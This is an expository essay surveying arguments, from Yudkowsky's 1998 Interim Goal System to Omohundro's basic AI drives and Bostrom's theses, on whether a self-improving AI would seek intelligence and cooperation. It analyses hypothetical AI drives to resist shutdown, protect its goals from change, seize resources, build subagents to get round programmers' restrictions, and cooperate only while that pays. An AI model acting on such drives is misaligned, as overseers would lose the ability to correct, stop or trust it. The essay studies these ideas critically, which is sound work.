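# Whether a self-improving AI that does not know its future goals would seek intelligence and cooperation

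## The question, three readings of it, and the terms it needs

People who try to predict how a very capable AI system would behave often do not know what the system will be for. They can still look for means that serve almost any end, and predict that the system will pursue those. Greater intelligence is usually the first candidate, and some authors add the ability to work with other agents. The literature on whether a self-improving AI that does not know its future goals would seek these two things goes back to 1998, and the answer depends a good deal on what "does not know its future goals" means.

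Suppose a team of engineers switches on a system that can read and rewrite its own code. They tell it to spend a month improving itself, after which they will give it a task. The task may be to design a drug, run a port or settle a fishing dispute between two countries, but the engineers do not say which. They also do not say what the system should get better at. It could work on its general reasoning, or earn money and rent more computers. It could practise negotiation, which the fishing dispute would certainly require and the port probably would too. Or it could guess that the task will be to design a drug and spend the month on chemistry.

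### The basic terms

A system like this is a *seed AI*, which Yudkowsky (2002) defined in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". "Recursive" means that each version helps to build a better one, as a machinist might use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, then repeat the process with the new machine. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to improve slowly at first, because it would understand only small pieces of itself and would improve them against simple performance measures that its programmers supplied.

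A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a further goal. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a special drive to buy tickets. Similarly, an AI could work hard to improve its own intelligence without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

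Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard form of two theses about goals that recur throughout the debate. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and kindness. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, an ambulance driver and a getaway driver may drive equally well for different ends. The "more or less" allows for some exceptions, such as a very dim system that could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely.

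The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people with all sorts of plans do it because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with those plans. Bostrom's list of these shared instrumental goals includes cognitive enhancement but not cooperation, which is one reason to consider the cases for intelligence and cooperation separately.

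### Three ways for a goal to be unspecified

The goal may be *hidden*, meaning that the agent knows its goal but observers do not. Arbital imagines a traveller who finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables on a distant planet. She cannot tell whether the builders, who knew their own goal, wanted cars or computers. She can still infer that there were builders, because moving matter and energy efficiently would serve a huge range of purposes.

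The goal may instead be *pending*, meaning that the agent does not know it yet but expects to have one and can assign probabilities to what it will be. These probabilities are its goal distribution. *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a very simple model of this. Let *u* be a score that rises by one with every paperclip in the world. The agent's utility will be *u* if some future event happens and −*u* if it does not. The event has a 50% chance, and the agent cannot affect it. One more paperclip today is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the agent has no reason to make or destroy paperclips. It does have a reason to gather resources, because it will need them whether it ends up making paperclips or destroying them.

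Or the goal may be *absent*. An agent that ranks no outcome above any other has nothing to prepare for. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* gives the example of "InertBot", a system that cares about nothing in the outside world and so does nothing. Stipulating that the AI is intelligent does not rule out such systems, because, as *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out, an agent's intelligence alone does not imply that it has goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, excludes them by assumption. He writes that a system that assigns the same utility to every outcome has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent, so his formal model gives such systems probability zero.

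An agent with a pending goal has a strong interest in being prepared, while InertBot, which has no goal, has no such interest. The two cases are easy to confuse. The LessWrong post itself describes an agent with a pending goal as one that "currently has exactly zero motivations", which is right about paperclips but misleading about everything else.

A small calculation shows how much the answer depends on the reading. It uses *expected value*, the average worth of an option's possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $100, for example, has an expected value of $10.

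Suppose the engineers' system has only two possible future goals, the drug and the port, with equal odds (all numbers here are invented). Success is worth 1 and failure 0. A month of general self-improvement gives the system a 0.6 chance of success at either task. A month of chemistry gives it a 0.9 chance for the drug and 0.2 for the port, and a month of logistics gives it 0.2 for the drug and 0.9 for the port.

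- If the goal is pending, general self-improvement has an expected value of 0.6. Chemistry has 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and so does logistics. The system should improve itself in general.
- If the goal is hidden, the system knows which task it cares about and specialises, for an expected value of 0.9. An observer who averages over her own ignorance gets the same 0.6 and 0.55 as before, predicts general self-improvement, and is wrong whichever goal the system has.
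- If the goal is absent, success is not worth 1 to the system, or anything. Every way of spending the month comes out equal and no prediction follows.

A general-purpose means such as intelligence is therefore easier to justify for a pending goal, where it only has to beat specialised means on average, than for a hidden goal, where it has to beat them for most goals taken individually. Results obtained under one reading do not automatically hold under another, and authors do not always say which reading they are using. Tarsney makes his reading clear. He models our ignorance by drawing an agent's utility function at random, and he assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change. His random agents therefore have hidden goals, unlike a system waiting for its task.

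The pending reading also has a weakness, because its conclusion depends on the goal distribution. If the odds of the drug rise to 95%, chemistry is worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, and the system should choose it over general self-improvement. The LessWrong post makes the same point with a joking example. An agent unsure whether it will want more paperclips or fewer would badly want to head the committee that sets the world's number of paperclips, but would care little about the committee for staples. To get an agent that gathers resources of every kind, one has to give it a wide spread of possible goals.

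Other arguments hold for a hidden goal but not for a pending one. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to stop others from altering its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. This makes sense for an agent with a goal to protect, but a system that aims only to do well at whatever task it is given has no such reason to stop anyone from assigning it one.

### Four strengths of claim

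"It would seek intelligence" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. *Usefulness*: more intelligence would help with many goals.
2. *Pursuit*: most agents would put some effort into getting more of it.
3. *Priority*: they would put it before other means.
4. *No limit*: they would go on getting more, whatever it cost them in other respects.

The question about the seed AI is about priority. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from presenting or interpreting evidence for usefulness as evidence for something stronger.

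In his definition, Bostrom says that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Two philosophers have objected to this inference from usefulness to pursuit. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on the resources it takes, the risk of failure and what else the agent could be doing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, instead emphasizes that agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other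 people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

An agent has reason to prioritize a means, and not just pursue it, only if that means is better than the best alternative as well as better than doing nothing. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco may be better than staying at home if you want to go, but somebody else is selling a ticket for $400. For intelligence the comparison can go either way. Gallow describes a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, so any pause to enhance its own cognition would just keep you waiting. Bostrom allows that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence, and that an agent for which thinking has serious drawbacks may prefer to have less of it. But Arbital suggests that an agent which is going to think about technology at all should do so early,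 because it can then use its inventions more times. The same presumably holds for improvements in thinking, which gives an agent reason to put intelligence first in time if it has a lot of work ahead, unlike the system fetching milk.

The claim of no limit matters mainly to arguments that AI could bring about a catastrophe. Thorstad uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for a closely related claim, that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He notes that he hopes to be paid every month, and that very few people who hope for this also seek total control of the world. The seed AI question does not require such a strong claim, because a system could put intelligence before everything else during its month of preparation and then stop when the task came.

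Authors also differ on what counts as "most". Arbital sets the threshold, admittedly arbitrary, at 90% of the goals that can be written as reasonably short computer programs. One of Tarsney's definitions requires only that an agent with random goals be more likely to choose one of two options than the other. Gallow requires even less, counting an act as convergent if an agent choosing among *n* acts takes it with a probability above 1/*n*. With five acts, 21% is enough. Two authors can therefore both call an aim "convergent" when one means that it is nearly certain and the other that it is only slightly favored.

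### Cooperation: the ability and the disposition

Claims about cooperation need one more tool, the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two firms agree to exchange data. Each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to send its real files (cooperate) or worthless ones (defect). They will never deal with each other again. The payoffs are:

| | The other firm cooperates | The other firm defects |
|---|---|---|
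| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other firm cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If it defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. So defecting pays better whatever the other firm does, and the other firm can work this out too. Both defect and get 1, when both could have had 3. (If the two expect to meet again and again, the fear of retaliation can change the answer.)

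There are two ways out of this. First, the firms can sign a contract under which a defector pays a fine of 3 to a third party. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is now the better choice for a firm that cares only about its own payoff. The skill of reaching and keeping agreements that benefit all parties is called *cooperative ability*. It includes finding such a deal, working out what the other side wants, drafting the terms and checking that both sides comply. Second, a firm can send its real files without a contract, even though it could get 5 by defecting. That firm has a *cooperative disposition*, a tendency to cooperate when defecting would bring a higher payoff in the short run.

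Skill at cooperating and willingness to keep faith can exist separately. A good confidence trickster understands people, wins their trust, and then cheats them for the payoff of 5. A decent but naive trader always sends the real files but never thinks to propose a contract. Negotiating well is therefore weak evidence that a system will keep faith when nobody can punish it.

The ability to cooperate may also be less useful than it seems. Yudkowsky suggests that people value cooperation so highly because each human's intelligence is limited, so hard problems take many humans. He observes that six people have an edge over one person, but one person has a far larger edge over six chimpanzees. A mind that can add hardware to itself may be able to solve problems by itself that humans need a team for. Arbital gives another reason to doubt the case for cooperation. An AI that wants paperclips would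 get more of them by trading with humans and respecting their property than by doing nothing, but it might get even more by taking what it needs. If so, respect for property fails the test of priority. Both arguments are strongest when the AI is much stronger than everyone around it and weakest when it faces equals.

A disposition to cooperate is harder to derive from instrumental reasoning alone than negotiating skill is. Bostrom warns that a system which cooperates only as a means would abruptly stop once it expected to achieve more by destroying humanity. He also describes a case in which the disposition is worth acquiring. An agent may miss good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side, so it might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. But for a system with a pending goal, keeping its word will sometimes rule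 out what its eventual task requires. Negotiating skill carries no such obligation, so the system has a simpler reason to develop it. The system has reason to adopt the disposition as well only if the partners it will need can tell whether it has one.

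## A seed AI with no goals, 1998–2001

The idea that machines might build better machines is older than the term "seed AI". In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat every human at every intellectual task could design a better machine than humans could, and the new machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarizes the thesis as the claim that this process could continue until machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. The thesis does not explain why a machine able to start this process would do so.

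In 1998 Yudkowsky, then in his late teens, proposed a reason that was supposed to apply even to a machine with no goals. He called it the Interim Goal System and included it as a section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design for a seed AI that he announced that September, when it was about half finished (Yudkowsky, 1998). He defended the idea in a companion essay and on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *The Superintelligent Will*, was one of his critics on the list.

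### Why Yudkowsky left the goals out

Yudkowsky called a goal *arbitrary* if programmers impose it at startup, *interim* if the AI works it out for itself while it does not yet know what is worth doing, and *external* if a superintelligence would eventually know it to be worth pursuing. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had no idea what the external goal would be, though he thought the feeling of pleasure was the most plausible candidate.

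Yudkowsky wanted designers to keep arbitrary goals out of the AI because he thought such goals would not survive self-modification. In a post of 12 September 1998 he told them to check the AI's reasoning about goals, make sure it knew that it was fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) compares two AIs that differ only in how they came to have joy as a goal. Bostrom's has "maximize joy" built in with no justification, while Yudkowsky's has reasoned its way to joy as an interim goal. At first they make practically the same choices. Then each redesigns its own goal system, which Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to do early on. His AI can rebuild the goal from the beliefs that supported it, but Bostrom's finds no reasons behind the goal and may take it for a leftover of bad programming.

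Bostrom had already objected that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it. If so, an AI that wants joy has good reason to preserve that goal carefully as it improves itself. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because he knew evolution had produced it. But a person who does that is usually acting on something he values more, so the example does not show that reasoning alone can remove a final goal.

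### From no goals to more intelligence

When Bostrom expressed disbelief that an AI could find its own goals, Yudkowsky (1999), in the thread *FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, gave him the derivation. With its last step supplied from *Comparative AI disasters*, it runs as follows:

1. The AI starts with a blank slate. It considers two possibilities: either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or all goals have a value of zero. It does not know how probable each is.
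2. If all goals have zero value, every option is as good as every other. This possibility cannot favour one choice over another, so it cancels out of the decision.
3. The AI can therefore act *as if* some goal G has value, without having to believe that one does.
4. The AI does not know what G is, but it has general rules that apply to any goal. One such rule is that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. "Think about G" becomes its first subgoal.
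5. A superintelligence would be more useful for G than the AI's current intelligence is. So the AI should become more intelligent.

At some unknown point the AI would be intelligent enough to learn what G is, and would replace its interim goals with the external one. Of the three readings of an unspecified goal, the argument is meant to turn an absent goal into a pending one. If it works, even a system that starts out like InertBot has a future goal to prepare for.

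Yudkowsky thought the reasoning held for people too. His *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) gave a version for non-technical readers, in which the question was "Why should I get up in the morning?" He said that an AI with a blank-slate goal system could reason its way to goals with nonzero value.

### Whether the zero-value case cancels

The arithmetic of step 2 is sound. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has value, and let V(*a*) be the expected value of option *a* if so. If no goal has value, *a* is worth 0. The expected value of *a* is then

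*p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × V(*a*),

and the difference between two options *a* and *b* is *p* × (V(*a*) − V(*b*)). Making *p* smaller shrinks the difference but never reverses it. Say that self-improvement is worth 0.6 if some goal has value and idleness is worth 0.1 (the numbers are invented). With *p* at 1%, the expected values are 0.006 and 0.001, and self-improvement still wins.

At *p* = 0 both are worth nothing. Yudkowsky accepted this, and in *Singularity Analysis* he gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value, at which point its Interim Goal System would collapse and it would stop acting. He did not worry about this as long as the probability of worthlessness was below 100%. The resulting agent is odd, because it works just as hard when there is a one-in-a-billion chance that anything matters as when it is certain,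 but stops entirely when the chance is zero.

The cancellation also requires that the two possibilities be the only ones. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, denied this because some goals might have value to one agent and none to anyone else. He wrote that an AI might break him down for spare parts and rightly count that as good, while he rightly counted it as bad. His own goals would then give him reasons to act even if nothing had value for everyone, so this case would not cancel out.

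I think a distinction helps here between two decisions.

Fabulich's objection weakens Yudkowsky's argument for building the AI more than it weakens the AI's own reasoning. A human deciding whether to build the AI cares about some things even if nothing is valuable to everyone, so Fabulich's case does not cancel out of her decision. It does cancel for an AI with no goals of its own, which has nothing at stake in that case.

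A harder problem is that cancelling the zero-value case does not show which option is better in the case that remains. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that because nobody knows morality to be arbitrary, the "probabilistic landscape of desirability isn't flat", but a landscape that isn't flat could favour either more intelligence or less. G might be that there should be as much understanding as possible, or that no mind should ever surpass a human's. More intelligence serves the first goal and frustrates the second, so if the two are equally likely and equally important, they cancel. To favour intelligence, the AI needs a distribution over goals in which those that intelligence serves outweigh those it frustrates. Later formal models specify such a distribution, whereas Yudkowsky's derivation has only unknowns in its place.

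### Why intelligence should come first

An AI can accept steps 1 to 4 without making intelligence its interim goal. To make the two AIs in *Comparative AI disasters* comparable, Yudkowsky replaced the usual link between G and superintelligence with a link between pleasure and the good. The same blank-slate reasoning then produced an AI that pursued joy. The interim goal therefore depends on what the AI believes about G, and its designers supply those beliefs at the start.

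Another member of the list used similar reasoning to put survival first. He wrote that whether morality is objective or subjective, it is always a good decision to live and prosper, if only because that gives one time to think about such questions. Survival and intelligence both help an agent that does not know what is worth doing, and ranking them requires knowing how much an hour's work would add to each.

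Yudkowsky had a theory of what an hour's work on intelligence would gain. In *Singularity Analysis*, he proposed that an AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and how efficiently its code uses that power. A smarter AI can write more efficient code and become smarter still. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process takes off. If the gains shrink towards nothing, the AI is stuck at a bottleneck. He guessed that a seed AI would be stuck until it understood its own architecture, and would then rapidly pass the human level. An AI at a bottleneck might do better to seek or wait for more hardware than to keep rewriting its code. His theory therefore supports putting intelligence first only while the returns are good.

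He told Bostrom that an AI which understood the risks of modifying itself would be cautious until it reached superintelligence, without programmers having to give it caution as a goal. A botched change to its code could shut it down, and a botched change to its goals could cause a catastrophe without limit.

### Whether "most correct" smuggles in a goal

Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich the same day, 24 March 1999. He said that his section on Interim Goal Systems was out of date and that he had separated the idea from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option in any choice is "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. Yudkowsky held that this assumption was enough for an AI to make the choice, even if it started with no goals.

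But knowing which option is most correct does not make a machine take it. A commenter on *Real meaning of life has been found*, a later LessWrong post by an admirer of the early argument, asked, "If it has no goals, why is it even carrying out that calculation?" InertBot could work out the most correct option, if somebody made it do so, and still do nothing. For the conclusion to have any effect, something in the machine must make it act on judgments of correctness. A machine that always does what it judges most correct, and for no further reason, has a final goal in the ordinary sense, even though it has yet to learn what that goal requires.

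Yudkowsky answered in a post of 25 February 1999 that goals are only one way to connect a mind to its choices. An AI that can reason about its own choices can turn its conclusions directly into decisions, without a separate list of goals. This is plausible as engineering, since a program can steer towards something without containing any line labelled "goal". But the part that turns conclusions into decisions then functions as a goal. Bostrom (1999), in the thread *Posthuman mind control*, replied that to him intelligent behaviour meant "smart, purposeful action". Yudkowsky's AI is built to do what is right, so it starts without goals only in the sense that nobody has told it what is right.

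### A search with no test for success

The AI is also supposed to find G eventually. In 2008, Yudkowsky published a retrospective on these ideas. A commenter who had once shared them, and who by then defended a related scheme called "goal system zero", pointed out that nobody can program a search for objective morality, or for anything else, without specifying what counts as finding it. An AI that considers pleasure, knowledge and symmetry as candidates for G needs a test for accepting one and rejecting the others, and any such test already contains a view about what is right.

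In January 1999, Yudkowsky had suggested that objective morality might be defined as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. He hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choices, or at least rule out some of the same ones. This definition could help humans who have a superintelligence to consult, but it can't guide an AI that becomes one, because anything the AI chose would count as moral.

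People do seem to search for things they cannot define, such as a career that suits them. The commenter explained this by saying that people have preferences they cannot fully put into words. An AI might have such preferences too, but then its makers would have given it, perhaps by accident, the sort of starting values that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out.

Despite this difficulty, the AI can still get smarter. It can use ordinary tests to improve its prediction or programming skills long before it knows what those skills are for. But it loses its reason to improve them, because intelligence helps it find G only if something would count as finding G. The engineers' system that expects a task in a month does not have this problem, because its search ends when the engineers name the task.

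### The small part played by other agents

Cooperation plays little part in the early argument. The main exception is what Yudkowsky called the Mortal/Singularity Compact, one of the scenarios listed in *Singularity Analysis* in which humans and superintelligences might coexist. In it, each superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the race that created it, because one race in a quintillion may be able to check, before creating its own superintelligence, how earlier ones behaved. Cooperation here is a means to a reputation. Yudkowsky rated the scenario "low probability".

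Further down the list, he considered conflicts between superintelligences with different ultimate goods, which he found "very slightly plausible". Since stopping a project is easier than completing one, they might block each other until neither achieved anything in the galaxy. Both would gain from a truce, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but he did not mention one. He mostly expected superintelligences to agree about what was worth doing, which would leave them much less to negotiate about.

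Yudkowsky also doubted that a superintelligence would keep its word on principle. He wrote in March 1999 that humans evolved personal integrity only because they are fallible, have different goals and can hurt each other. When Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, proposed a rule of long-term self-interest that he thought would make an AI harmless, Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong". He accepted that an AI might adopt such a rule as an interim goal, but only as a rule of thumb.

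Yet his three conditions for integrity describe a young seed AI fairly well. It makes mistakes, its programmers may want something different, and they can switch it off. Yudkowsky came close to this idea in one remark in *Comparative AI disasters*, where he said that a properly designed AI would have "screamed for advice" before changing its goal system. That AI would use other minds to catch its errors, but it would not bargain with them, and the derivation gives it no reason to practise bargaining.

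### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky estimated an 85% chance that any seed AI humans could design would, at some level of intelligence, be certain to replace its arbitrary goals with "logical" ones. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences might keep arbitrary goals, even ones programmed by humans. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis later made a closely related possibility a standard assumption.

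He first retreated from this position in a post of 14 September 2000, where he wrote that programmers could give an AI default goals, to take effect if there was no "meaning of life". He still expected interim goals to appear, but he thought a programmer who knew this could make them part of a coherent whole. Bostrom had pressed him towards something similar in February 1999, asking what harm it could do to start the AI off with respect for human rights if an objective morality exists and an AI would discover it anyway.

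*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) made designing benevolent goals the main task. Yudkowsky kept part of the earlier search for goals, since he wanted an ideal AI to do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But the programmers now had to give it a starting point. In January 2002 he described the "Meaning of Life" FAQ as "substantially outdated".

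In 2008 he recalled that the fallback had seemed a minor patch. He had felt that people who helped his project out of altruism should not have cause to regret it if life turned out to be meaningless, so he tried to work out what morality to write into the AI in that case. For the first time he had to think about morality in technical detail, without relying on a mysterious "rightness" that a superintelligence would recognize. Over the following years the original theory failed.

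Yudkowsky identified the flaw as his unjustified assumption that what is right is whatever a "universally compelling argument", one that would move any mind, would support. This flaw is deeper than the cancellation, because even if some goal really does have value, a superintelligence might know that and not care. To get from a blank slate to good behaviour, Yudkowsky needed every sufficiently intelligent mind to be moved by what is right, and he had given no reason to believe that it would be.

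An AI built to carry out whatever task it receives does not need that belief, because its makers have supplied the motivation. A more modest version of the cancellation argument applies to it. If the engineers never come back with a task, it may not matter how the system spent the month, so it can ignore that possibility and prepare for the tasks they might bring.

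## Basic drives and universal instrumental values, 2007–2012

Yudkowsky had tried to derive a reason for self-improvement without assuming any goal. Stephen Omohundro, who ran an AI company called Self-Aware Systems, started from a machine that already has a goal, whatever that goal is. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

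The robot knows its goal even if nobody else does. The argument therefore applies directly to an AI whose goal is hidden from others. It applies to an AI still waiting for its goal only where the reasoning does not require the AI to know that goal.

### Self-improvement and its price

Omohundro began with self-improvement because a robot that finds a more efficient algorithm, or a faster way to learn, performs better for the rest of its existence. But the robot must run long enough afterward to make up for the time the improvement took. Suppose a rewrite keeps it from playing chess for a week and then lets it play 10% more games (an invented figure). It needs ten weeks of play to make up for the lost week, so it should leave its code alone if its owner is going to scrap it in two months. The engineers' system loses less by improving itself during its month of preparation, since it has no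 task to interrupt, but it still gives up time it could spend on chemistry.

Bad edits also last, so if the robot accidentally changes its goal while making itself faster, it may work against its present goal from then on. Omohundro therefore expected a system to study its own design and make its goals explicit before it changed anything. This means self-knowledge would come before greater intelligence. He did not expect restrictions to stop the system for long. If programmers gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build a second agent to do the computations it could not do itself.

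Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, had also given a rule for dividing resources among the parts of a system. A body, for example, has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would bring more benefit than the same added volume of lung, the heart should be larger and the lungs smaller. In the best design, an extra cubic centimetre brings the same benefit in either organ. If *U* is expected utility and *h* and *l* are the volumes of the heart and lungs, then ∂*U*/∂*h* = ∂*U*/∂*l*. He called this rule the Resource Balance Principle and applied it to code, memory and the division of resources within a group.

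The principle does not rank intelligence above other abilities. Suppose the first day of work on general reasoning raises the chance that the engineers' system succeeds by 5 percentage points, the second by 3 and the third by 1, while a first day of negotiation practice raises it by 2. The system should spend two days on reasoning and the third on negotiation. If the first day of negotiation practice added 6 points instead, the system should start with negotiation. These figures leave out the advantage that better reasoning may also help the system learn negotiation faster.

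### Rationality and the bookie

The drive towards rationality is based on a theorem from economics. Omohundro imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $200, the agent spends $600 on three trips and ends up where it started.

Inconsistent beliefs can cost money in a similar way. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Only one ticket can win, so the agent spends $1.20 to get $1.

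Omohundro called these weaknesses "vulnerabilities". By the theorem, an agent without any of them must act as if it assigned a number (a utility) to every outcome and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Agents have reason to remove their vulnerabilities partly because other agents can exploit them, as when a bookie profits from an inconsistency. But bookies and natural selection only act on mistakes that actually come up. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month, because evolution had never prepared it for bumpers. A self-improving AI could look for such weaknesses in advance and remove them, provided that this did not take too many resources.

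The proviso matters because the theorem shows only that an irrational agent *can* lose. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, notes that such an agent loses assets in certain circumstances, but objects to the inference that AIs will therefore re-express their goals as a utility function. Bostrom adds that an agent which never meets a clever bookie, or has a policy of not betting, loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs and may save itself a lot of thinking. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes a milder claim, that a sufficiently powerful system approximates the best behaviour its resources allow.

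### Keeping the goal, staying on and getting more

The arguments for the other three drives are simpler. An agent judges its future by its current goals, so one that loves books has reason to stop an arsonist from turning it into one that burns them. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The first is a strange utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for replacing that function with a zero. The second is a utility function so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable memory. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is a conflict in which an agent might make itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and then show its enemies the change to deter them.

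Self-protection follows because a chess-playing robot cannot play once it is unplugged. This assumes that nobody else will pursue the goal in its place. Bostrom points out that software able to make exact duplicates of itself need not care much about any particular copy. Resource acquisition follows because computation and physical work both use space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), so having more of these helps with almost any goal.

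Omohundro thought designers could counteract this last drive with goals that limit the use of resources, though he expected the pressure to remain. Bostrom gave the example of an agent whose limited goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to keep recounting them, since each check makes it slightly more certain of success. It would have reason to do this only if checking sacrifices nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do.

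Two of the three drives, self-preservation and acquiring resources, also apply to the engineers' system, because it has to be running when the task arrives and more computers would help with most tasks. The third, protecting its final goal from change, does not apply yet because the system has no final task.

### Whether someone must program the drives in

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong argued that an AI would have none of these drives unless somebody programmed them in. On this view, general intelligence is only a potential. A human infant without any desire for food, status or sex would not grow up to seek a fortune, however clever it was, because it would have no reason to use its abilities. Similarly, a program told to reach Africa, but not to hurry, would have no reason to travel there faster than continental drift would carry it.

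Several readers replied that specifying a goal is enough, just as a chess programmer specifies checkmate and leaves the program to find the moves. One of them added that any risk of breakdown is a reason to hurry. If being in Africa is worth 100 and the program has a 0.00001% chance of malfunction or destruction each year, waiting a year lowers expected utility by 100 × 0.0000001 = 0.00001. An agent that maximizes expected utility will act on even this tiny difference, as long as hurrying lowers expected utility by less.

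The objector accepted this for a full expected utility maximizer, but thought such a system would be a sophisticated design that nobody was likely to stumble on. The disagreement is then about what people will build. Another reader pointed out that a program picked at random from all possible programs may well do nothing, but that people write programs for a purpose. They would probably include a function that looks for better options, and the worry would be bugs in that function.

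Omohundro (2016) later stated the drives as conditionals in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and you can play better by improving your algorithms, then you should try to improve them. This is a good answer to the claim that each drive must be programmed separately, because a system that pursues its goal and discovers that better algorithms would help acquires the drive without being programmed to have it. However, the conditional doesn't account for the resources needed to rewrite the algorithms.

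It also leaves open whether real agents work this way. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies a related assumption, that either AIs would have different motives from a significant subset of humans, or ordinary humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The critique calls this potentially plausible but finds no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

The engineers avoid part of this dispute because they tell their system to improve itself. But they don't tell it what to get better at, and on that point the objection has some force. A system that measures its progress only on puzzles it solves alone will never learn from its scores that it is bad at negotiating.

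### Omohundro on other agents

Cooperation is not one of Omohundro's drives. In the 2008 talk, other agents appear mostly as adversaries who exploit mistakes, or as possible victims of an AI with no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting resources. But he described conditions under which an AI would do better to make deals with others than to rob them.

In the 2007 talk, Omohundro proposed "energy encryption". A weaker system scrambles its store of energy so that only it can unscramble it, and throws away the key if a stronger system takes over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the store holds 100 units, an attack uses 20, and peaceful trade would bring the stronger system 30. Attacking would yield 100 − 20 = 80 without encryption, which is more than trade would bring, but 0 − 20 = −20 with encryption, which is less. This works even if the stronger system has no goodwill,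 as long as it believes the key would be thrown away.

He also said in the 2007 talk that an AI would want protection for property rights, for the sake of its own preservation.

Omohundro (2009) devoted a talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, to cooperation. He said that two entities may cooperate if their goals support each other, if they can avoid getting in each other's way, or if at least one has compassion for the other. If they fight, each might make its own structure so complicated that rivals have to waste resources on sensing and modelling it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction", and argued that all sides have an incentive to replace it with peace because it drains everyone's resources.

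Omohundro thought that weaker entities might survive alongside stronger ones because posing a hard problem is easier than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the product can take an enormous amount of work. His argument assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. This assumption is probably not enough, because it guarantees only that the worst cases are hard, and a weak entity needs to produce problems that are hard in practice.

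These defences also work only against an attacker that wants something from its victim, so they do not help a weak system that is merely an obstacle. Still, they make the ability to negotiate most valuable to the weaker party, which a seed AI is likely to be at the start. It might therefore want to learn to negotiate earlier than its eventual strength would suggest.

### Bostrom on the limits of cognitive enhancement

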